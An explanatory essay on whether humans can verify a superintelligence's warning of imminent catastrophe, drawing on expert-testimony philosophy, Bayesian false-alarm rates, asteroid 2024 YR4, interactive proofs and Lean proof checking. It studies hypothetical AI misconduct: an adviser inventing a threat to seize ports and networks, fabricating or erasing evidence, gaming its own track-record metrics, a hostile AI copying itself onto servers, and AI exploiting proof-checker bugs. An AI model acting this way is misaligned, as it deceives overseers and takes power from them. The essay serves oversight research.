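# Can humans verify a superintelligence's claim that catastrophe is imminent?

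## The problem of a warning from a far more capable system

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If such a system warned of a disaster that nobody else had noticed, people would have to decide whether to believe it, although they could not repeat its reasoning and might not see its evidence. Philosophers study a milder form of this problem, in which a layperson has to judge an expert's claims. Computer scientists study another, in which a weak machine checks a strong one's answers.

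The example used throughout is hypothetical. A government consults a superintelligent adviser, which warns that a hidden group will release an engineered virus within 72 hours and asks for temporary control of laboratories, ports and networks to prevent it. No police force or intelligence service has heard of the group. The warning contains several claims, including that the group exists and that the measures are necessary, and officials might accept some and doubt others.

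The stakes are highest where emergency powers depend on such a report, because the system that reports the emergency then gains power from it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that an acute crisis creates pressure to let a highly capable system act beyond its mandate, and that its effectiveness makes approval afterwards likely. A government that cannot check the warning can either hand over control whenever the system reports an emergency, or refuse and risk ignoring a real one.

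### What the adviser sees, infers and predicts

There is an epistemic asymmetry between the adviser and the officials, meaning that they differ in what they can observe, infer and predict, including each other's reactions.

The adviser observes more than the people it warns. It may have read every order for synthetic DNA from the past year, along with shipping records and network traffic that no human team could get through. This is an ordinary kind of gap, like the one between an intelligence agency and the public, which the agency can narrow by opening its files.

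The adviser also infers more, so officials with the same records might not see what it sees. Rost separates two reasons why people fail to follow a system's reasoning. The first is opacity, where people lack the tools or the permission to look. An example is COMPAS, a program used in criminal sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer kept the workings a trade secret, but COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand. The second is incomprehensibility, where people can inspect every step and still cannot follow. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since it would give up its advantage if it kept to reasoning humans can follow. That is a plausible account of how the adviser reaches its conclusions, but humans may still be able to check them, because some answers, like the combination of a safe, are hard to find but easy to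 test.

The third gap is in predicting how the other party will react. The adviser may know which minister fears pandemics, which phrasing will get past a sceptic and which document will end the discussion. Oversight normally assumes that the person who delegates a task can monitor whoever carries it out. Rost warns that a radical capability gap could reverse this, so that the agent understands its principal far better than the principal understands the agent. This also weakens the remedies for the other two gaps. Opening the files and explaining the reasoning both help, but the adviser picks the files and writes the explanation, and it can do both with its listeners' reaction in mind.

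### Verification, trust, understanding and persuasion

Verifying a claim means finding evidence for it that would probably be missing if the claim were false, without relying on the speaker's honesty. Suppose the adviser names a warehouse, the police find a freezer of vials there, and a laboratory outside the adviser's control finds an unknown virus in them. The officials have verified part of the report, at least if the adviser could not have planted the vials.

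Officials who accept the report on the adviser's word are trusting the adviser. Trust can be reasonable, and most of what anyone knows rests on it, but whether it is justified depends on how reliable the speaker is. Understanding a claim means grasping why it would be true. An official may understand how a small group could build a virus and still have no reason to think that one has. A technician can confirm that the vials contain the virus without understanding how the adviser tracked it down.

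People can be persuaded of a claim without verifying or understanding it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of them at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. The debaters chose the British policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, but the AI systems still moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after a conversation with an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Because the debaters chose positions they could argue persuasively, the size of the shift doesn't show which positions are right. Likewise, an official who finds an AI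 adviser's briefing convincing has still not verified its warning.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in this experiment to the amount of information it gave, so the result doesn't prove that AI already predicts its listeners better than people do. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive a system could be if it could foresee how its audience would react.

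A false report can result from honest error or deceit. In honest error, the adviser wrongly assesses the threat as real, for example because it has mistaken a vaccine project for a weapons project or someone has fed it forged records. In deceit, the adviser reports a threat it does not believe in, perhaps because it wants the ports and networks. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) draws on a relevant distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between mere sources of information and informants. People check the calibration of a mere source, such as a thermometer, but with an informant, such as a speaker, they also ask about honesty.

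The adviser must be checked for both honest mistakes and deceit. A system that makes honest mistakes will tend to make them on test cases too, so testers who know the right answers can count them. The same tests can miss deceit, because a deceitful system can pass every one and then lie once when the answer matters.

### Laypeople and experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is a modern starting point for the human version of the problem. Hardwig noticed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. In his account of such beliefs, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B may not have done the inquiry, may be incapable of doing it, and may be unable to assess or even understand what A found. Hardwig argues that B's belief can still be rational, and that someone who insisted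 on independent judgment about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Scientists are in B's position too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just to collect the data. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper came about.

On this view the officials might be right to defer, since the adviser is more capable than they are. But Hardwig allows that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. He thinks these failings matter less among peers, who test each other's arguments and expose the offender. Much of the safety of ordinary deference comes from this checking. A patient who cannot judge a cardiologist relies on other cardiologists who can. A superintelligence far beyond every other expert has no peers to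 check it, so Hardwig's exceptions matter more here than in any case he had in mind.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can do better than blind trust. His novice faces two experts who contradict each other and has to decide which one deserves more credence. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
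- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge the experts' expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The officials are in a worse position than this novice because they have only one adviser and no comparable rival to consult. Track records lose the least value in their case, and evidence about interests keeps some of its value. Arguments are still slightly useful, but agreement and appraisal by humans are close to worthless.

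Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot determine its truth and exoteric if the novice can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so he suggests judging how the experts perform in debate. An expert who rebuts every point, while the rival leaves points unanswered, probably knows more. He concedes that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A superintelligence would win such a debate against any human whether its warning was true or false, so winning would not be evidence that the warning was true. That leaves only the exoteric statements in its argument, such as a claim that there is a freezer in a warehouse, which anyone can go and check.

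Agreement adds evidence only if the people who agree could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own claim. Biologists who endorse the virus report because they can find no fault in it are in nearly the same position as those followers. Other AI systems of similar capability might provide better evidence, provided they reached their conclusion independently.

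Appraisal by meta-experts fails for a related reason. A university can certify a doctor because its examiners have mastered the doctor's methods and facts, but no human examiner has mastered the adviser's. An institution could certify that the adviser had answered many questions correctly, but that would only summarize its track record.

Interests are more promising. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The researchers need not have been lying, since interests also bias sincere judgment. An AI system could have a similar bias if its developers had rewarded it for raising alarms. Officials can see what the adviser is asking for, and that a system bent on power would ask for the same thing, but they cannot see its aims. A court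 can look up a human witness's employer and fee, whereas the adviser's aims come from a training process.

Humans cannot learn much by asking the adviser about its aims. Petruzella argues that any training that shapes a system's statements about its own inner states makes those statements suspect, whether they affirm or deny those states. The argument is about claims of consciousness, but it applies equally to assurances of good intentions.

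Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about expertise. Only experts can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A novice who sees someone get many such questions right in advance can infer that the person has real expertise, without acquiring any. The method carries over to a superintelligence because it needs only outcomes that ordinary people can recognise.

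Even so, an adviser's track record can mislead. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, when an adviser says it averted a disaster, it is unclear whether the disaster would have happened otherwise. Rost adds that a system with better models of the world than people have can anticipate and influence the measures they use to score it.

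Levy goes on to reject the whole project. He argues that applying any of the five criteria properly takes expertise the novice lacks, and that in practice people use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This is convincing for long-running disputes such as the one over climate change, where each side has its own credentialed spokesmen and accuses the other of bias. It is less convincing against the eclipse example. Levy grants that some records are easy to read, but replies that disputes with such records do not last, so the criterion has usually settled what it can already. A warning from a new kind of adviser has no long history of dispute behind it, and nobody has yet exhausted the easily read evidence about it.

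Several of the five sources fail at once because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance for themselves. Rost finds the same pattern in political institutions. A central bank may be opaque in its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so the other checks still work when one is weak. When the capability gap becomes radical, the checks weaken together.

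### Bayes' rule and the false-alarm rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence has come in. It needs the probability beforehand (the prior) and two facts about the evidence: how probable it is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. For a threat T and a report R:

P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(R | T) × P(T) + P(R | no T) × P(no T)]

Suppose the chance of a threat like the virus in any given week is 1 in 1,000, and the adviser would report a real one 90% of the time. These figures are invented. The remaining unknown is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the adviser reports a threat when there is none, through error or deceit.

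In 100,000 weeks there would be 100 real threats, and the adviser would report 90 of them. In the 99,900 weeks without a threat, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would produce 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the adviser's 1,089 reports, or about 8%, would be true.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 weeks | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 999 | 90 | about 8% |
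| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 90,000 | 99% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the threat is real than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Odds of 1 to 999, times 90, come to 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. (How probable the threat must be before a government should act is a separate matter, which turns on the costs of acting and of waiting.)

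An adviser can become much better at catching real threats without its warnings becoming much more likely to be true. If it never missed a threat, the probability that a warning is true would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it caught only half of all threats but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, that probability would be 98%.

Security engineers ran into the same problem with software that detects intruders on computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considers a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

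With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an alarm is 99% likely to be true in the virus case but only 66% likely with Axelsson's perfect detector, mainly because the virus case assumes a prior 50 times higher. If the weekly chance of an engineered-virus threat were instead 1 in 100,000, the 99% in the best row of the table would fall to 47%.

Bayes' rule also bears on the earlier philosophical debate. Hardwig held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the truth of what the expert claims. In the probabilistic sense they are, since a report that is more likely when the threat is real raises the probability of the threat. Goldman used the same reasoning to make his point about followers exact. When a second expert agrees with the first, the likelihood ratio grows by this factor:

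P(second agrees | first reports, threat real) ÷ P(second agrees | first reports, no threat)

If a panel of scientists would endorse the adviser's report 80% of the time whether or not it was true, its endorsement would not change the odds that the report is true. If the panel would endorse 80% of true reports and 20% of false ones, its endorsement would multiply those odds by 4. With an adviser whose false-alarm rate is 1 in 100, that would raise the probability of the virus threat from 8% to about 26%.

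Verifying a warning therefore largely means bounding the false-alarm rate. This holds for physical evidence as well as testimony. The vials in the freezer are strong evidence to the extent that the police would be unlikely to find such vials if there were no plot.

When officials have only the adviser's word, the false-alarm rate is the chance of an honest mistake plus the chance of a lie, and the larger of the two dominates. Suppose years of testing have shown that the chance of an honest false alarm is only 1 in 100,000 each week, but officials cannot rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance each week that the adviser would invent a threat. The total is then about 1 in 1,000, and the probability that the virus is real is 47%, compared with 99% if honest mistakes were the only risk. More tests for honest mistakes would barely change the 47% figure. To raise it, the officials need evidence about the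 adviser's honesty, or evidence about the virus that does not come through the adviser.

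## What a claim of imminent catastrophe asserts

When the adviser warns of the virus and asks for emergency powers, it makes four claims, each with its own logical form:

- Threat: there is a group that has an engineered virus.
- Forecast: if nobody acts, then the group will cause a catastrophe.
- Deadline: it will do so by a certain time, here within 72 hours.
- Remedy: nothing milder than control of laboratories, ports and networks would work.

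Each part of the claim builds on the ones before it. An official who gives the threat a 90% chance of being real, and gives each of the three later parts a 90% chance if the earlier parts are true, should give the whole claim only a 66% chance. International law makes similar distinctions. A state that pleads necessity for breaking an obligation must show that the peril was grave and imminent, and that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest.

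### Exhibits and alternatives

A single example can prove a "there is" claim. If the police find the vials and an outside laboratory identifies the virus, they don't have to search anywhere else to know that the virus exists. Refuting such a claim is much harder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the philosopher's view that nobody can definitively show "unicorns exist" to be false, because a unicorn that isn't in one place might be in another. Similarly, if the police find a warehouse empty, the group might still be in the next town.

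The officials are therefore better off if the adviser's claim names a location. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper required the statements that test a scientific theory to have the form "There is an X at Y". Once the adviser has named Y, a search there can count against its claim as well as for it. People must still agree to accept the result, and Popper compared this to a jury's verdict, which a later court can overturn.

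"Nothing milder would work" is a universal claim because it covers every milder measure. Popper argued that one counterexample can refute a universal claim about the world, but no number of favourable cases can prove it. The officials might establish that closing a single port and making a public appeal would both fail, and still not have thought of the measure that would succeed. They can't easily find a counterexample either, because they will have time to try only one or two measures and can only predict how the others would have turned out. The adviser could list more alternatives than anyone else, but if it wants the ports, it has a reason to leave some out.

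Proof of the threat can even weaken the case for the remedy. If the police have an address where they can check for vials, they can also raid the building, a much milder measure than taking over every port.

Nothing a superintelligence shows officials can settle whether its forecast is right, because the forecast describes a future that everyone hopes to prevent. Officials have to rely on general knowledge, such as how viruses spread and how often armed groups carry out their plans. They also need to know what "if nobody acts" means in the forecast. If ordinary police work and border checks would stop an armed group, officials don't need emergency powers to deal with the threat.

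A deadline makes a forecast easier to test, because a forecast that disaster will come "eventually" can't be disproved by waiting. It also limits the time for testing. The last moment at which the remedy would still work matters most to the officials, and it can come long before the disaster.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A warning about an asteroid is close to the best case for checking, because others can observe the asteroid themselves instead of relying on whoever raised the alarm. A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), along with NEODyS in Italy, calculate impact risks from observations made around the world. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that all three soon put the chance of it hitting Earth in 2032 at roughly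 0.05%.

The figure then climbed for seven weeks. By 27 January 2025 all three centres' estimates were above 1%, the threshold for an international warning. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers, issued its first formal notification outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the probability as 1.3%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight stopped new observations from 9 to 15 February. On 18 February NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, ESA's at 2.8% and NEODyS's at 2.3%.

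The estimated probability of impact fell sharply within days. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 1.5% for 19 February and 0.28% after the following night's observations. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, based on data up to 23 February.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this pattern is normal. The observations fit a range of possible orbits. New data narrow the range, and while Earth remains inside it, a growing share of the remaining orbits hit Earth. Once Earth falls outside the range, the probability drops to almost nothing.

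At least 63 observatories and other facilities supplied more than 500 observations. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, credits the number of observers with keeping analysts from being misled by the biases of a single station. The agreement among the three centres is weaker evidence. They used the same observations, and in January, while their estimates still differed, they met to compare results and agreed that their estimates should all cross 1% at the same time. Borzych writes that the centres kept their own methods, but their joint crossing of 1% on 27 January was still weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would have been.

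Most people could not check for themselves and had to trust astronomers, though they could choose among many who did not depend on one another. An independent astronomer in Japan helped to confirm the discovery with a 26-centimetre telescope, but by late February most of the decisive observations came from some of the largest telescopes on Earth.

The remedy remained an open question throughout. On 5 February the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, judged that it was too early to recommend any mission. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so the agencies could wait about three months for more data and lose little. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) lists many launch windows and several kinds of mission, including one that would strike the asteroid to deflect it. Even if an impact had been certain, deflection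 might not have been necessary, because an asteroid about 60 metres wide threatens a region, which people might be able to evacuate.

After Earth was known to be safe, the asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) ruled that out with images that the James Webb Space Telescope took on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups analysed the images separately and got consistent positions. The paper predicts that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and rules out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

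### Three harder cases

In the virus case, examining the vials could show whether the threat exists. Laboratory tests could also support part of the forecast, such as the claim that the virus infects human cells, but the rest depends on what the group intends. The 72-hour deadline also depends on the group's plans, which the group can change, though seized messages might reveal a date. Officials could list some milder measures and have public-health experts compare them, but nobody could show that the list was complete.

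Now suppose the adviser warns that a hostile AI has secretly copied itself onto servers around the world and is preparing an attack. Here too, investigators could obtain direct evidence by seizing a server that was running the program. But the program might delete itself before they arrived, and an adviser skilled enough to find it might also be skilled enough to fake it. Finding the program also would not show that it was hostile. Whether it would cause a catastrophe depends on its aims and abilities, and it decides when to attack, so it could act sooner if it noticed the investigation. To choose a remedy, the officials would have to judge which defences could stop an opponent that is better at computer security than they are, and the adviser may tell them that only another superintelligence could.

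The hardest case is a danger that follows only from science humans do not yet have. Imagine a new industrial catalyst that is harmless according to all known chemistry. The adviser warns that it will set off a runaway reaction in the oceans once enough of it has washed into them. Examining the catalyst would not give officials the proof they need, because the danger depends on an unknown law of nature, and a law is a universal claim. Popper thought that a theory gains support by surviving risky predictions, as Einstein's did when observers in 1919 confirmed that the sun's gravity bends starlight. The adviser could predict that a sealed tank will show a small, harmless effect that existing chemistry rules out. If the effect appeared, the new theory would become much more credible, but officials would still be relying on the theory alone for whether the reaction would happen in an ocean, how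 much catalyst would trigger it, and therefore how long they had to act.

The table shows how far humans could check each part without relying on the adviser's honesty.

| Case | Threat | Forecast | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Yes, with telescopes | Yes, from known physics | Yes, to the day | Partly: experts can compare missions and evacuation |
| Engineered virus | Yes, if police find the vials | Partly: the virus is testable, the group's intentions less so | Only if plans turn up | Partly: experts can compare the measures they think of |
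| Covert hostile AI | Partly: exhibits may vanish or be fakes | Hardly: it depends on hidden aims | Hardly: the AI can change its timing | Hardly: humans cannot judge the defences |
| Danger from unknown science | Partly: small-scale predictions are testable | Only through the new theory | Only through the new theory | Only through the new theory |

### When people act and nothing happens

Suppose the government grants the adviser its powers and no virus appears within the 72 hours. This outcome is consistent with a false warning, but also with a true warning and a successful remedy.

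Bayes' rule shows that a quiet week after the remedy can count slightly against the warning but never in its favour. If the remedy was certain to work, a quiet week was equally likely whether or not the threat was real, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate of the threat. If the remedy would have stopped only 80% of real attacks, the ratio is 0.8, and an official who thought the threat 47% likely to be real should lower that estimate to 42%.

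The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". A warning that prevents a disaster can look false afterwards. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy named this problem partly after the biblical prophet Jonah, as Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* recounts. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall, but its people repented and the city survived, which made him look like a false prophet. Jonas is right that a warning isn't discredited just because the catastrophe doesn't happen, but a liar could use the same defence after every false alarm.

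Astronomers learned where the asteroid was going and found that it posed no danger. Nobody moved it, so it was not an averted catastrophe in this sense.

When people do intervene, they can still use other evidence to tell a true warning from a false one, and the most direct is seized material. Suppose police raid the warehouse the adviser named, and that if the threat were real, they would find the vials 95% of the time. Finding none would then cut the probability of the threat from 47% to about 4%. Finding vials would raise it sharply, unless someone had planted them.

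Traces can remain even when the police seize nothing. A group within three days of releasing a virus would probably have spent months buying equipment and exchanging messages, and investigators can look for records of this after the emergency. But some remedies destroy such traces. If the adviser wipes every server on which it says the hostile AI is running, nobody can find out afterwards whether the AI was there. Independent investigators would need to copy the disks first, because an adviser that carries out the remedy could also erase or fabricate evidence.

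A third kind of evidence comes from comparable places where nobody acted. If twenty countries ban the catalyst and one keeps using it, that country's coastal waters may show whether the reaction begins. The comparison works only if the danger was just as great there. If a group planned to attack only one city, it would leave other cities alone even if they kept their ports open. And if a catastrophe would strike the whole planet at once, there is no separate place to use for comparison.

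### Verifying a single stated probability

A superintelligence might report a probability rather than claim certainty, such as a 3% chance that a group will release the virus within 72 hours. This may be more honest than a flat prediction, but it is harder to check, because 3% could be the right estimate whether or not the release happens. Likewise, NASA's 3.1% estimate was not a mistake just because the asteroid will miss. Scoring many past forecasts can show how good a forecaster is, but not whether this particular figure is right.

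The outcome can still favour one forecast over another, provided nobody acts. If the officials' own estimate was 1% and the adviser had said 90%, a week without a catastrophe would favour the officials' estimate by a factor of about 10 (99% against 10%). If the adviser had said 3%, the factor would be only 1.02 (99% against 97%).

Verification is more useful if it means that other people can derive the figure from the evidence. For 2024 YR4, the impact probability was roughly the share of possible orbits that hit Earth, with each orbit weighted by how well it fitted the observations. Anyone with the data and the physics could calculate it, but the three centres' peak figures still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%. Analysts can get different results by weighting observations differently or discarding different outliers, so recalculation confirms a range rather than an exact value. The virus case has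 no agreed model to recalculate from.

The officials could also test whether the adviser's figures are consistent with each other. Suppose it says that finding the vials would raise its estimate from 3% to 60%, while an empty warehouse would lower it to 1%. It must then put the chance of finding them at only about 3%, because 0.034 × 60% + 0.966 × 1% comes to 3%. If it also said that the search would probably succeed, it would contradict itself. Farnocchia published a forecast of this kind on 4 February 2025, two weeks before the impact probability peaked. His simulations showed that the probability could exceed 20% but would probably drop below 0.1%, and it did drop below 0.1% within three weeks. Consistency is a weak test for a superintelligence, though, because a capable liar can keep its figures consistent, so the search itself is better evidence.

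Another check is to compare warnings with how often the event is known to happen. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, so a 1% warning should come about once in 50 years. Someone who issued a 1% warning about a different asteroid every month would be implying an impact about every eight years, which is clearly an exaggeration. Nobody has a comparable figure for engineered viruses.

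A single probability can also obscure which part of the claim is in doubt. The adviser might be sure that the group exists but think an attack unlikely, or it might doubt that the group exists. These doubts call for different investigations, so the officials should ask for a separate probability for each part. They should not assume that an adviser is more honest because it gives a low probability. If they would hand over the ports for a 3% risk, a deceitful adviser would do better to claim 3% than 99%, because a week without an attack would not discredit the lower estimate.

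## What a weak checker can prove against a stronger speaker

A capable liar can keep its figures consistent, but greater capability doesn't help a liar pass some tests. Computer scientists have designed such tests, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. In these proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the statement.

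### Two balls and a colour-blind official

Suppose a colour-blind official holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to the official. The adviser says that they differ in colour. The official can test this:

1. The official shows the adviser one ball in each hand, then hides both hands.
2. The official tosses a coin out of the adviser's sight, and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. The official shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed hands.
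4. The official repeats this 20 times and rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

If the balls differ, the adviser can see which hand holds the red one and will answer correctly every time. If they are identical, the adviser can't see whether they were swapped and can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Superintelligence doesn't improve those odds, because the adviser has no information about whether the balls were swapped.

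Twenty right answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of about a million. An official who gave the claim odds of 1 to 1,000 beforehand should now give it odds of about 1,000 to 1, even though the official still can't see the difference.

The test works only if the official flips a real coin and there is no camera behind the official's back. The coin is needed because people who try to choose at random fall into patterns, which an adviser that is good at predicting people could exploit. Even under these conditions, the test proves slightly less than the adviser claimed. It shows that the balls differ, but not necessarily in colour, because a scratch on one ball would let the adviser tell two red balls apart.

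*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition of an interactive proof, which requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover can always get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover, even one with unlimited computing power, has more than a small chance of getting the verifier to accept it. In the example with the balls, that chance is about one in a million, and each extra round halves it. The verifier must also run in polynomial time, which means its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length.

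### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. So if a computer could work out an answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even over billions of years, a strong enough prover can convince a weak verifier of that answer in a reasonable time. For example, a prover could convince a verifier that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves, even though the verifier could never search through all the possible games.

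The method is to turn the claim into arithmetic and then ask about numbers that were not in the original question. A toy version uses the formula g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. A dishonest prover says the total is 10.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 8x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 10.
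2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41. The true figure is 36.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 16y + 10. The prover needs values that add up to 41, so it sends 21y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) directly. The answer is 122, while the prover's formula gives 157, so the verifier rejects.

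A prover who lies once must keep lying in later rounds, until the verifier can check a lie with a single calculation. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover escapes a round only if the verifier picks the crossing point. If the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, the chance of that is at most one in a million. Four values are easy to add by hand, but with 100 variables there would be about 10^30 values, and the verifier would still need only 100 rounds and one final calculation. The proof of Shamir's theorem uses a more elaborate version of this method.

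Officials could use such proofs for any part of a warning that is pure computation. If they and the adviser agree on a model of how epidemics spread, the adviser can prove what the model predicts without the officials having to run it, but the proof doesn't show that the model is right.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the simplest proof system, the prover sends a single message containing a written proof, and the verifier checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

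On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a paper. Outside mathematicians could therefore verify the proof before they understood it.

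The code was 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. On large multi-core machines, one checking program accepted it in just over three minutes and another in about 28. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria that it met:

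- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs accept the raw proof.

Computers can test the last three, but the first needs human judgment. That judgment was fairly easy here because the statement is short: wherever the Riemann zeta function is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of the input is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to suit the prover.

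Formal statements can be hard to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these 290 did not state the paper's main theorem.

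A written argument can also differ from its formal version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning so that Lean will accept it. The paper found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written one. The formal proof still establishes its own theorem but gives readers no reason to trust the written argument. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because there was no written argument to match.

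A superintelligence might also attack the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checks on an exported data file that malicious code in the original source could not affect.

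Officials could ask the adviser for a formal proof that a hidden group will release a virus within 72 hours, but the proof would need premises about the world, such as that a certain shipment contained a fermenter or that a bank account belongs to a certain person. Sutherland lists only three axioms behind the Riemann proof, all standard in Lean. A proof about the virus might need thousands of nonstandard premises. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they are true.

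### When the truth depends on the world

To check premises about the world, a verifier has to consult something outside the proof, such as a laboratory test, a police search or a human judgment. Computer scientists model such a source as an oracle, which answers questions but cannot be inspected. A proof system relativizes if it works with any oracle.

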